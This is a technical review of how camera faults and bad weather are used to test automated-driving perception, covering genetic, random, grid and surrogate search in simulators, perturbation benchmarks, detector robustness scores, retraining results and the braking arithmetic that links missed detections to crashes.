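SiMOOD works in three stages. In the generation stage, a genetic algorithm searches for promising combinations of perturbations. The simulation stage applies the selected combinations to every frame of a drive in CARLA. The evaluation stage records hazards, the detector's scores, processing time and memory use.

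A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection to improve a group of candidates, called the population, over many rounds, called generations. The small example below uses invented numbers to show how such a search can work on camera faults.

The tester first has to encode each candidate in a form that the program can cut up and change. An ordered list, such as "light smoke, light condensation", is enough here. The program fills the first population with random lists.

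It then gives every candidate a score, called its fitness. One possible formula is

F = w·D + (1 − w)·(1 − S)

where D is the drop in the detector's confidence in a pedestrian compared with the clean image, and S is the average strength of the perturbations, from 0 to 1. The weight w determines how much the tester cares about damage compared with mildness. Four candidates might score as follows:

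| Candidate | Drop D | Strength S | Fitness at w = 1 | Fitness at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoke, heavy condensation | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Light smoke, light condensation | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Light rain, medium pixel dropout | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Light glare, medium colour cast | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

If only damage counts (w = 1), the heavy pair scores higher, and the search will end with images so poor that testers could have found them without a search. At w = 0.6 the light pair scores higher, which is more informative. But if w is too low, the search becomes useless. At w = 0.3 an unaltered image scores 0.70 and beats the light pair's 0.67, so the population drifts toward perturbations that do nothing.

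The next step is to select parents. A common method is to draw two candidates at random and keep the fitter one, repeating this until there are enough parents. Weak candidates are sometimes selected, which is useful because they may contain one good part.

In crossover, the program combines perturbations from two parents. It can turn "light smoke, light condensation" and "light rain, medium pixel dropout" into "light smoke, medium pixel dropout" and "light rain, light condensation". Mutation then makes a small random change to some of the children, such as raising the smoke from light to medium or replacing the dropout with glare. Without mutation, the search could only rearrange the perturbations in the first population. The children form the next generation, often together with the best of the parents, and the program scores them.

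After many generations, a population can consist largely of copies of one successful candidate, which leaves the tester with one finding instead of many. To check SiMOOD for this problem, Ferreira and colleagues counted the different candidates it produced at each value of an adjustable parameter, ω. The count covered 440 candidates from searches with various population sizes and numbers of generations.

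Testers then run the remaining candidates in CARLA, where a car with an automatic emergency brake drives through the scenario with the chosen perturbations applied to its camera. This closed-loop step is necessary because low confidence in a few images doesn't mean that the car will crash. The opposite error is harder to catch, because a combination that the search discards for looking harmless in single images never reaches the simulator, even if it would have caused a crash over a whole drive.

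*SiMOOD* claims in its abstract that its method finds a set of hazards at least ten times faster, but the abstract doesn't name the method used for comparison. If the comparison was with testing all 30,450 pairs, a tenfold saving would still leave two days of simulation, and random sampling might do equally well. A tenfold saving over random sampling would be a much stronger result.

### The hazards that SiMOOD exposed

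Ferreira and colleagues show three hazards, each caused by a single perturbation. In one, the car crashed into a fallen tree that the detector had missed. In another, condensed water on the lens caused a false detection. In the third, the car hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke.

The fallen tree is a different kind of out-of-distribution data from a camera fault, because the picture is clear but shows something unfamiliar to the detector. The false detection shows that a bad image can make the detector report objects that aren't there as well as miss real ones, and a car that brakes hard for a smudge may be hit from behind.

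Testers could find these three hazards without a genetic algorithm, because trying all 175 perturbations one by one, at one minute per drive, takes less than three hours. The algorithm is worth using only for combinations, and the slides give one example. The detector found the pedestrian under either of two perturbations alone, but when both were applied together, even at a lower intensity, it could miss the pedestrian and cause a hazard.

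This can happen without any complicated interaction between the two perturbations. Suppose the detector's confidence in the pedestrian is 0.90 in a clean image and the car ignores every box below 0.50. One perturbation lowers the confidence by 0.25, to 0.65, and the other lowers it by 0.20, to 0.70. Each is harmless alone, but if the two losses add up, the confidence falls to 0.45 and the car ignores the pedestrian. A test report that lists both perturbations as "passed" would therefore be correct but misleading. Reporting the remaining confidence in each test would be more useful, because it shows how close the detector came to missing the pedestrian.

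Ferreira and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two perturbations produced subtly different images and could change the outcome. A genetic algorithm that can choose the order freely will select whichever order causes more harm, even if that order can't occur in a real camera. A tester should discard a hazard found in such an order unless it also appears in the physically correct one.

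The evidence is narrow, as stated in the slides. Ferreira and colleagues tested one detector, listed as "YOLO v6" (YOLO is a family of fast object detectors), on variations of one fixed scenario. The same pair of mild faults might be harmless to another detector, or to this one if the pedestrian wore a brighter coat. But the example shows that harmful pairs of mild faults exist, which is reason enough to test combinations.

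### Random, grid and surrogate search

When the number of simulated drives is limited, the simplest alternative to a genetic algorithm is to choose combinations at random. Suppose 30 of the 30,450 ordered pairs are hazardous. A tester then needs about 2,900 random pairs, or two days of simulation, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding all 30 would take almost the full 21 days. The great advantage of random sampling is that testers can use the results to draw conclusions about the whole set. If 3,000 random drives produce no hazard, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 combinations are hazardous. A genetic search that finds no hazard does not support this conclusion, because it may have tested mostly similar, harmless combinations.

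In a grid search, the tester divides every setting into steps and tries all combinations. This is practical for two or three settings and produces a map that is easy to read. With ten steps each, three settings require 1,000 drives and six require a million. A grid also wastes drives on settings that have no effect. If smoke density matters and smoke colour doesn't, a 10 × 10 grid uses 100 drives to test only ten densities, whereas 100 random drives test 100 different densities. The grid can easily miss a narrow range of dangerous densities that lies between two steps.

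A surrogate model is a fast substitute for the simulator. The tester might run 300 drives with varied faults and record how close the car came to the pedestrian each time, then train a small statistical model to predict this distance from the fault settings. The model can rate thousands of new settings in seconds, and the tester simulates only the 20 that look most dangerous or have the least certain predictions. Retraining the model on those results improves its next predictions. Ten rounds bring the total to 500 drives, or a little over eight hours.

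| Method | How it picks the next test | Where it works well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | Describing the whole set of combinations | Rare hazards |
| Grid | By a fixed plan | Two or three settings | Hazards between the steps |
| Genetic | By changing and mixing the best candidates so far | Lists of different faults | Hazards far from its early successes |
| Surrogate | By the predictions of a cheap model | Slow simulators and smooth settings such as fog density | Abrupt, isolated hazards |

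Genetic and surrogate searches both depend on near misses to guide them toward a crash. If the car stops 4 metres from the pedestrian with a little condensation and 2 metres away with a little more, the search can try adding more condensation. If the car always stops at 4 metres except with one particular pair of faults, the distances give no guidance, and neither method is likely to do much better than chance. Testers therefore prefer to score a drive by a distance or a time rather than by whether it ended in a crash.

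### Searching over roads as well as faults

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) offers two search methods. The first, a greedy search, starts each perturbation at a low intensity and raises it until the car fails or has passed all five levels. This gives engineers a threshold for each perturbation that they can use directly. But because the search tests one perturbation at a time, it would never find SiMOOD's mild pair.

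The second method is a genetic search. Each candidate has four numbers: the type of perturbation, its intensity, the number of turns in the road and the average curvature. This search also applies only one perturbation per drive, so it finds combinations of a fault and a road, such as a blur that causes harm only on sharp bends.

The type of perturbation was hard to encode as a number. A genetic algorithm often mutates a number by a small amount, such as from 7 to 8, which helps only if candidates 7 and 8 behave alike. If the faults were numbered alphabetically, a small step could lead from a faint blur to a blinding fault. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 perturbations by how much they harmed the driving. They ran 2,450 simulations, testing each perturbation at five intensities on ten roads that the car could complete with clean images. The network under test, DAVE-2, steers directly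 from the camera image without an object detector. The ranking may differ for a car that relies on one, because a fault that hides lane markings can leave pedestrians clearly visible.

Their tool scores each drive on four separate measures. The first two are the car's average and maximum distance from the centre of its lane, and the search maximises both. The third is whether the car completed the road. The fourth is the time until it failed, which the search also maximises. This is surprising because it favours late failures over immediate ones. By default the search runs for 50 generations of 75 candidates, or 3,750 drives, although the paper allows for up to 7,500. At 30 simulated seconds per drive, 7,500 drives take about 62 hours in real time, longer than the ranking study. A search this large makes sense only because it also varies the road.

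The limit on a fault's strength matters as much as the search method. Any camera-based car fails when its image is black, and a search without a limit will find something close to that. Leonhard and colleagues had three people independently increase each static perturbation until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive, then set the maximum just below that point. Every failure within this limit therefore comes from an image that a person could still have used to drive, though a real camera might never produce it.

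Sharifi and colleagues address a harder version of the problem, in which both the traffic situation and the detector's behaviour vary. Their method, MLCSHE, keeps a population of driving scenarios and a population of detector behaviours (sequences of images and the boxes that the detector returns for them). A scenario is dangerous only in combination with certain detector mistakes, so it can't be scored alone. The program therefore pairs each scenario or behaviour with a few partners from the other population and scores the pairs. With 100 scenarios and 100 behaviours, testing every pair would take 10,000 drives, while giving each scenario and behaviour three partners takes at most 600.

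MLCSHE searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions rather than for the worst crash. Knowing where this boundary lies helps in building a runtime monitor, which has to react before the car crosses it. In the CARLA simulator, with the open-source driving system Pylot, MLCSHE found significantly more distinct stretches of the boundary than random sampling or an ordinary genetic algorithm, and found them faster. This held for reasonable definitions of "close to the boundary" and a fixed search budget. The result supports guided search, but suggests that an ordinary genetic algorithm is not always the right way to guide it.

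### A single crash may be chance

Sharifi and colleagues assign each region of conditions a probability of being safe because, they argue, a tester cannot label a whole region as safe or unsafe. Pedestrians in CARLA move at random, so the same fault may lead to a crash in one drive and a safe stop in the next. Neural networks can also respond very differently to two nearly identical images.

A search makes this randomness more troublesome because it keeps the worst results. Suppose 1,000 harmless candidates each have a 2% chance of a crash caused only by a pedestrian's unlucky path. About 20 of them will crash, and the search will select them as parents and report them as hazards. Testers can catch these false alarms by repeating the drives, because a candidate with a 2% chance of crashing has less than a one-in-a-million chance of crashing in five or more of ten new drives. Fixing the simulator's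 random numbers doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the crash happen every time but the tester still learns about only one path the pedestrian could take.

### Why failures found by a search are not frequencies

When a search algorithm chooses the test cases, the share that end in a crash does not measure the risk of a crash, even within the simulator. Suppose 30 of 30,450 pairs are hazardous, or about 0.1%. A good genetic algorithm finds some of the 30 and then uses many of its remaining drives to test those and similar pairs, so the share of crashes among its tests can easily reach 40%. A better algorithm would raise the share further, even with the same car. The stated purpose of *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) is to make high-risk events more common. It uses a genetic algorithm in six CARLA scenarios, with a fitness function that includes distance, time, speed and the likelihood of a collision.

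The share of crashes also ignores exposure, the share of real driving that takes place under each condition. Suppose a car meets pedestrians in three conditions, with these invented numbers:

| Condition | Share of real encounters | Chance of a crash | Share of drives in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear camera | 98.99% | 0.001% | 0% |
| Light condensation | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Heavy smoke | 0.01% | 80% | 90% |

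The risk of a crash per real encounter is each condition's chance of a crash multiplied by its share of real encounters, added up over all conditions. This comes to 0.014%. Using each condition's share of the search's tests instead gives 72% for the same car, about 5,000 times as much. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how common each condition is on real roads, which neither a genetic algorithm nor a simulator can supply.

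Some tests depart even further from how often faults occur in real driving by choosing where in the image a fault appears. Leonhard and colleagues can use GradCAM, a method that marks the parts of an image on which a network relies most, to make droplets start in those parts. If those parts cover 5% of the image, a randomly placed droplet would start there one time in 20. This helps find a network's weak spots but exaggerates how often rain would hit them.

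The same bias can distort a comparison of two detectors. Suppose a tester searches for failures of detector A, collects 200 of them and then runs detector B on the same 200 cases. A fails in all of them because the tester chose them for that reason. B may fail in only 120 and look much safer, but a search directed at B might have found 200 other cases that A handles well. A fair comparison needs cases chosen independently of both detectors, or at least an equal number of cases from a search against each.

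The failures that a search finds are most useful when engineers study them individually. Each is an image sequence, with known settings, in which the car did something dangerous. Engineers can replay the sequence, find which component failed, fix the problem and run the sequence again. They then need to repeat the search, because the corrected car may have new weaknesses that the earlier failures don't reveal.

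## Which camera failures do the most damage, and what mistakes do they cause?

A search for the worst cases uses most of its drives on a few harmful combinations, so it doesn't show engineers which faults to deal with first. To compare faults, testers have to apply each one to the same images or roads. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) brought this kind of benchmark to driving by applying a range of corruptions to existing test images. It used fixed strengths, so the results show how well a detector does at each strength but not where it begins to fail.

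### Failure modes, component by component

Secci and Ceccarelli (2020), in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, began with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in reliability engineering. The engineer lists the ways in which each component can fail, works out the causes and effects, ranks the failures by risk and then deals with the riskiest. Risk here combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences. Applied to a car's front camera, the method gave 26 failures:

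| Component | Failures |
|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness (up to a black or white image), blur, cracks, broken stabiliser, dirt, flare, raindrops |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, ice, heat, sand, water, salt water, wind |
| Camera body | Electrical overload |
| Bayer filter | Loss of colour |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, banding, bright lines, dust spots |
| Image signal processor (ISP) | No output, no demosaicing, or no correction of noise, sharpness, lens distortion or colour fringes |

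Secci and Ceccarelli could not rank the failures because nobody had published how often each one occurs in car cameras. They used simulation instead, which can show only how severe each failure is.

A program imitates the camera failures by altering finished images. It leaves out failures that deliver no image at all, such as an electrical overload, and those without one definite appearance, such as heat damage. For dirt, ice, cracks, condensation, raindrops and banding, it blends a fixed picture of the problem into every frame. The harm done by simulated condensation therefore depends on which picture was chosen and how strongly it was blended in.

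### Driving with a broken camera

The driving test used CARLA and a 2019 network that drives using a single front camera. At each step, the network receives one 384×160-pixel image and the car's speed. It predicts five points for the car to drive through, and a simple controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking. The network doesn't draw boxes around objects, so this part of the study shows how faults affect driving but not which objects the network missed.

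The tests ran each fault setting on the same 150 drives in a small town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. A third of the drives went straight ahead, a third included one turn, and a third followed longer routes. A drive failed if the car hit something or took longer than the route would take at an average of 10 km/h. With 31 fault settings and one set without faults, there were 4,800 drives, or about 160 simulated hours. *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, the longer 2023 journal version by Ceccarelli and Secci, reports 2,700 runs (about 80 simulated hours) and adds a test of object detectors.

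The 2020 paper gives the share of drives that ended in a collision for the most and least harmful faults in each type of weather. If a fault was not among the five worst, the table shows its highest possible value.

| Fault | Clear noon | Wet, cloudy noon | Hard rain at sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| White image | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Black image | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Strong blur | 47% | 63% | 60% |
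| Brightness × 2.5 | 69% | 33% or less | 27% or less |
| Strong noise | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| Condensation | 33% or less | 35% | 27% |
| Banding | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A few drives with all-black or all-white camera images still reached their destination, because a car can keep going straight on an empty road without seeing anything. Completing a straight drive is therefore weak evidence that the network can cope with a fault.

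Blur was the most harmful fault that left a recognisable picture, but the setting was extreme. It averaged pixels over 12×12 squares in an image only 384 pixels wide. In a 1280-pixel-wide image, the equivalent squares would be 40 pixels wide, about twice the width of a pedestrian 30 metres away. The network had seen blurred images in training, but this evidently gave it little protection against blur this strong.

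Among the least harmful failures, a single dead pixel in the corner led to 5 collisions in 150 drives and banding led to 6, compared with 4 for clean images. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, since 4 collisions in 150 drives is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%. In cloudy weather, one dead pixel led to three collisions and 1,000 dead pixels led to one. Secci and Ceccarelli suggest that dead pixels confuse the network less under a cloudy sky, but chance could explain this result. The training data may also matter, since it included images with missing pixels.

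Weather has a much larger effect on the brightness fault, because the fault multiplies all pixel values by 2.5, which pushes every value above 102 to the maximum of 255. In a sunny scene, much of the road and the buildings can exceed 102, so they turn plain white and lose their details. In a dark, rainy scene, most values stay below that limit and the picture only looks brighter. Light ice showed the opposite pattern, with 3 collisions in 51 sunny drives and 22 in the 99 drives in the two wet conditions. Testing only in good weather would therefore rank brightness and light ice in the wrong order.

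The ranking also changes with the definition of failure. A cracked lens and heavy ice were among the five faults with the fewest completed drives, but not among the five with the most collisions in any weather. This is probably because the car often stopped and ran out of time. Secci and Ceccarelli count such stops as safe failures and do not examine them further.

### Six car detectors and one driving network

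For the journal version, Ceccarelli and Secci applied 130 fault settings to photographs from KITTI, a public set of real driving recordings. They ran six detectors on the results, some using one camera and others a stereo pair, and measured average precision (AP) for cars. The detectors followed common trends, with losses ranging from almost negligible to dangerous. Ceccarelli and Secci conclude that engineers should treat camera failures as a credible threat to any of them.

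The detector scores and the collision counts have to agree at the extremes, because no detector can find a car in a black image, but there are good reasons for them to differ in between. The detectors worked on sharp photographs and the driving network on small rendered images, and only the driving network is known to have trained on blur, noise and missing pixels. Finding a car is also a different task from choosing a path. Ceccarelli and Secci describe drives in which the image was too disturbed for the network to work out a proper trajectory, although it could still avoid a vehicle straight ahead. The AP for cars would barely reflect that kind of failure.

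These networks all date from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages describe early systems. The more lasting finding is that the damage depends on the weather, the task and the counting method. A later benchmark provides numbers to check the effects of the task and the counting method.

### The same perturbations on two tasks

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of perturbation from the research literature and kept 32. They dropped those that changed the meaning of the picture, such as turning it upside down, and one blur that took 96 milliseconds per image, too slow for a simulator running at 30 frames per second. They set the maximum strength of each remaining perturbation by eye, much as Leonhard and colleagues later did, and divided each range into five steps. This makes the perturbations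 easier to compare than in the earlier study, because each one stops at roughly the point where a person could no longer understand the picture.

The first task was semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class such as road, car or traffic light. It used SegFormer, a transformer network that can directly relate distant parts of an image. The score was the intersection over union (IoU) between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over the classes. The second task was lane keeping and speed control with DAVE-2, the small steering network described in the previous section. In each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each of the five strengths, or 50 drives per perturbation.

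| Perturbation | Segmentation IoU | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Sample pairing (one part of the image blended into another) | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| False colour (colour channels swapped, inverted or averaged) | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Phase scrambling (image structure scrambled) | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
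| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Whole image shifted | Not tested | 20% | 64% |

Impulse noise, the closest match here to scattered pixel dropout, was one of the two worst perturbations for segmentation, cutting the IoU to 0.21 at full strength. Yet it stopped only 2 of 50 drives in Udacity and none in Donkey Car. Snow hardly affected segmentation but ended 35 of 50 drives in Udacity. The published averages for the 31 perturbations tested in both tasks give a rank correlation between harm to segmentation and harm to driving of 0.04 in Udacity and −0.31 in Donkey Car. A correlation of 1 would mean the order of harm was the same in both tasks, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. In Donkey Car, the perturbations that hurt segmentation more therefore tended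 slightly to hurt driving less.

A plausible explanation is that segmentation has to classify every pixel, including those of thin or distant objects, while lane keeping needs only a few long edges, which stay visible when scattered pixels are corrupted. DAVE-2 doesn't use SegFormer's output, so the result shows that two networks with different tasks have different weaknesses, not that a car steered by SegFormer's output would be safe in impulse noise.

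The two simulators agree better with each other, but their rank correlation is only 0.57. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the cars move. Udacity models wheel friction, whereas Donkey Car calculates the new position directly from the commands. They also trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 for each simulator. An engineer therefore can't assume that the most dangerous faults for one network in one simulator will also be the most dangerous for another car.

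With zigzag lines across the image, all 100 drives succeeded and the segmentation score stayed at 0.66, so Lambertenghi and colleagues' statement that all the perturbations expose failures is slightly too strong. SegFormer's results show that noise and fog can impair a transformer. But SegFormer classifies pixels rather than drawing boxes, and the detectors in Ceccarelli and Secci's study use the older convolutional design, so neither set of scores applies to a modern transformer detector.

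### How much bad weather can a detector take?

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measure how far a condition can worsen before the detector's answer changes. They begin with a clean image and add fog, for example, in steps of 2.5% of the program's maximum. At each step, they compare the detector's answer with its answer for the clean image. The answers match if the class is the same and the two boxes overlap sufficiently. The first strength at which they don't match is the first failure coefficient (FFC). In symbols, for an image x, a detector M and a program φ that adds fog of strength i,

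FFC(x) = the smallest i for which M(φ(x, i)) does not match M(x)

The robustness score is the average of this value over all test images. If a detector first fails at 20%, 60% and 100% fog on three images, its score is 60%. The test covered 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and seven conditions. The average scores over all seven were:

| Detector | Average first failure |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 71.9% |
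| YOLOv11s | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain objects and then classifying them. The YOLO detectors do both at once to save time. The result fits the common view that two-stage detectors are slower but more accurate, but it doesn't prove that the second stage made the difference. Detectron2 is a software library whose detectors include versions of Faster R-CNN, so the best and worst entries may differ more in their training than in their design. More than a third of Faster R-CNN's lead over YOLOv11s comes from brightening the image, which never changed Faster R-CNN's answer but gave YOLOv11s an average failure rate of 25%.

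The newer YOLO detector was barely more robust than the older one. It did slightly better in fog (61.1% against 59.0%) and darkness (90.5% against 88.5%) but worse in snow (15.1% against 19.3%) and in shadow. Detectors can evidently improve on clean benchmarks for years without becoming much more robust.

Some of these values probably reflect the weather program more than the detectors. In rain, the confidence of all four detectors dropped abruptly at about 40% and 60% strength. The two YOLO detectors first failed in rain at an average of 39.4% and 40.3%, right at the first drop. In snow, confidence dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% strength and then recovered as the snow got heavier, which is unlikely to happen in real snowfall. Pettersen and Zhu attribute both patterns to the weather program because every detector shows them at once. A measure based on the first failure is especially sensitive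 to such drops because it ignores any later recovery.

The score is also unsuitable as a safety limit. Faster R-CNN fails at an average fog strength of 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on it becomes dangerous above that strength. But an average of 70% could come from half the images failing at 45% and the other half at 95%. In that case, a car that kept driving until fog reached 70% would already have failed in half of the scenes. Their results do vary widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog and over 30 in two other cases. A safety limit should be based on the images that fail at the lowest strength, and it should use a physical unit such as metres of visibility instead of the program's percentage.

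### What retraining improves, and what it can undo

One remedy is to train the network on damaged images. Lambertenghi and colleagues gave SegFormer one extra round of training on perturbed images, then tested it in simulated weather which that training had not included. The IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog, from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, and from 0.66 to 0.72 in clear weather. The 0.72 comes from the results table, but the text gives 0.78.

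DAVE-2 also improved after extra training on perturbed drives. It completed 57% of the test roads in fog, up from 14%, and 78% in rain, up from 42%. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint. The same table lists only seven failures before retraining, which fits a success rate of about 50%. Steering became less smooth in most conditions, and in clear weather the measure of jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

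It is unclear how much of the gain came from the perturbations. Each network's extra training also used a street scene or roads it had not seen before, and both networks improved in clear weather too. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not train a second copy of each network on the same new material without perturbations, which would have separated the two effects.

Pettersen and Zhu examined four versions of a detector that a student racing team had built from YOLOv5s to find the cones beside a track. The first version, which had no training on bad weather, averaged 83.9% over the seven conditions. The second, trained further on synthetic bad weather, averaged 89.6%. Two further versions, trained on still more synthetic images and then on real images of bad weather, scored slightly below the second but above the first. Pettersen and Zhu describe this as diminishing returns.

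The average hides a decline in snow, where the original scored 72.4% and the best retrained version scored 69.7%. For sun flare, the second version raised the score from 65% to 92.5%. Pettersen and Zhu suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while learning a new one. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop in snow is under three points on 100 images and the extra training also added pictures of orange cones. Even so, engineers should retest every condition after retraining, including those the network used to handle well.

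### Five kinds of mistake

None of these studies counts a detector's mistakes by type, but their results support an explanation for several of the mistakes. The type matters because a car reacts differently when its detector misses a pedestrian than when it detects one who isn't there.

**Missed objects.** One example is the pedestrian SiMOOD's car hit in heavy smoke. As contrast falls, so does the detector's confidence, until it drops below the threshold at which the car accepts a box. In Pettersen and Zhu's fog tests, average confidence declined gradually. In their darkness tests, it stayed high up to about 90% strength, then collapsed to zero because the nearly black image had no information left. A car has some chance to slow down in time if confidence declines gradually, but not if it collapses suddenly. Real headlamps, which the program leaves out, would delay the collapse.

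Camera faults can make a network detect **false objects**. Condensation caused one in SiMOOD's tests. A stain or a group of dead pixels has edges, which a network may mistake for the outline of something on the road. Secci and Ceccarelli built a fault setting to provoke this, with two slanting black lines and a small black block in the middle of the view. Collision counts are a poor way to detect the effect, because a car that stops for an imaginary obstacle hits nothing and runs out of time.

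A detector can also report one real object several times. Pettersen and Zhu show a car that Faster R-CNN covered with multiple boxes, all but one of which count as false detections. Detectors normally produce many overlapping boxes and delete all but the most confident in each cluster. Duplicates remain if their positions differ too much to be grouped, and a blurred outline could plausibly make this more common.

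False detections with low confidence have little effect on AP. In the first section's street scene with five objects, adding ten false boxes at a confidence of 0.30 would leave AP at 55%, because they would come after the last correct detection when the boxes are ranked by confidence. Precision would fall from 50% to 19%, and a car that acts on boxes with a confidence as low as 0.30 would brake for all ten.

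**Wrong classes.** Segmentation shows this mistake most directly because it assigns every pixel a class, so each error confuses two classes. Removing colour from the image left SegFormer's IoU at 0.66, but false colours lowered it to 0.50 on average and 0.34 at worst. The network can apparently recognise most things by shape and brightness, yet wrong colours still mislead it. A greyscale image was also one of the least harmful faults in both wet conditions in Secci and Ceccarelli's drives. That result needs some caution, because only a collision or a timeout counted as a failed drive, and running a red light carried no penalty.

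**Shifted boxes** occur when the detector finds the right object but puts it in the wrong place. Uncorrected lens distortion or a lens that has moved in its mounting can cause this, even if the picture looks clear. When Lambertenghi and colleagues shifted the whole image, DAVE-2 completed only 20% of its drives in the Udacity simulator, the worst result there for any perturbation. They left shifts out of the segmentation test because the correct class for each pixel would have had to shift with the image.

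A small shift in an object's bounding box causes a larger distance error when the object is farther away. A system with one camera can estimate distance from how far the bottom of the box lies below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a 1280-pixel-wide image that spans 60°, a pedestrian's feet appear 55 pixels below the horizon at 30 metres and 28 pixels below it at 60 metres. If the bottom of the box is 5 pixels too high, a pedestrian at 30 metres seems to be 33 metres away, and one at 60 metres seems to be 73 metres away.

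A mistake is more dangerous if the detector reports it with high confidence. Pettersen and Zhu's results suggest that detectors may have become wrong without becoming less confident. In shadow and in brightened images, the YOLO detectors' answers had already changed at strengths of 20 to 25% on average, but average confidence hardly changed over most of the range of strengths.

The scoring method may instead explain these failures. Pettersen and Zhu scored only the object that the detector recognised with the highest confidence in each image. If the detector finds two cars in a clean image with confidences of 0.91 and 0.90, a faint shadow can reverse their order. The method then records a failure because the top-ranked car has changed, even though the detector still finds both. Scoring all objects against the ground truth would show which explanation is right.

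### How an average can hide distant pedestrians

Most faults hide distant objects first. In the camera just described, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 188×55 pixels at 10 metres but only 31×9 pixels at 60 metres. A blur 12 pixels wide softens the outline of the nearer person and almost erases the farther one. Fog makes this worse because it reduces contrast more at greater distances. Pettersen and Zhu name object size and distance as likely reasons for the wide spread in their results, but they didn't measure either.

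An overall score can largely conceal this loss. Take an invented test set with 1,000 cars and 100 pedestrians, 20 of whom are more than 40 metres away. The detector makes no false detections, so its AP equals its recall, and in fog it loses every distant pedestrian and nothing else:

| Group | Number | Found in clear air | Found in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Pedestrians within 40 m | 80 | 72 | 72 |
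| Pedestrians beyond 40 m | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| All objects | 1,100 | 990 | 972 |

With all objects pooled, AP falls from 90% to 88.4%, a change that many engineers would regard as minor. Averaging the AP for cars and the AP for pedestrians gives more weight to pedestrians, the smaller group, and lowers the score from 90% to 81%. The detector misses one in ten nearby pedestrians and all of the distant ones, whom the car would have the most room to avoid. The AP for pedestrians alone is 72%, which a reader could take to mean that the detector misses roughly one in four at every distance. A score for cars only, like the one Ceccarelli and Secci used, would not change at all.

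## When does a detector's mistake become a crash?

A detector that misses a distant pedestrian in fog usually detects them a few seconds later, when the car is closer. By then the car may have too little road left to stop. Whether it can stop in time depends on its speed, how long the mistake lasts, the tracking software, and the data from the other sensors.

### The road left for braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when its detector first finds a pedestrian standing in the lane ahead. Processing the images, confirming the detection and building up brake pressure take 0.5 seconds in total, during which the car keeps its speed. It then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

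d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 6.9 m + 13.8 m ≈ 21 m

If the detector normally finds pedestrians at 60 metres, the car has almost 40 metres to spare. Now let smoke cut the detection range to 18 metres. After the delay, 11.1 metres remain, and the car reaches the pedestrian at √(v² − 2a × 11.1 m) = 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h. The same smoke has very different consequences at other speeds:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Outcome with a detection range of 18 m |
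|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | Stops |
| 45 km/h | 17 m | Stops |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | Hits at 22 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | Hits at 43 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | Hits at 58 km/h |

At 50 km/h, smoke can cut the 60-metre detection range by almost two-thirds without causing a crash, but losing a few more metres causes one. This is one reason a detector's scores predict crashes poorly. The road surface matters too. If rain limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 26 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h.

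### Lost frames and the tracker

A short gap in the detections can have the same effect as a shorter range. At ten frames per second, each frame in which the detector misses the pedestrian shortens the distance left for braking by 1.4 metres. With a detection range of 25 metres, the car still stops after three missed frames, with about 10 centimetres to spare, but after four it hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h.

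The tracker can make such gaps better or worse. So that the car doesn't brake for every false box, many trackers accept a new object only after several detections. Suppose a tracker requires three in a row. With a detector that never misses, this takes three frames, which the delay of 0.5 seconds already includes. If smoke makes the detector miss the pedestrian in half of all frames, at random, three detections in a row take 14 frames on average. The car travels 15 metres during the additional 11 frames.

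Once the tracker has accepted an object, it can predict the object's position for a while after the detections stop. A fault injected when the car is already tracking a pedestrian will therefore do less harm in a test than one injected before the first sighting. The prediction assumes steady movement, though, so it becomes inaccurate when the movement changes. If a pedestrian standing at the kerb starts walking at 1.5 m/s just after the last detection, one second later she is 1.5 metres into the road, while the tracker still places her at the kerb.

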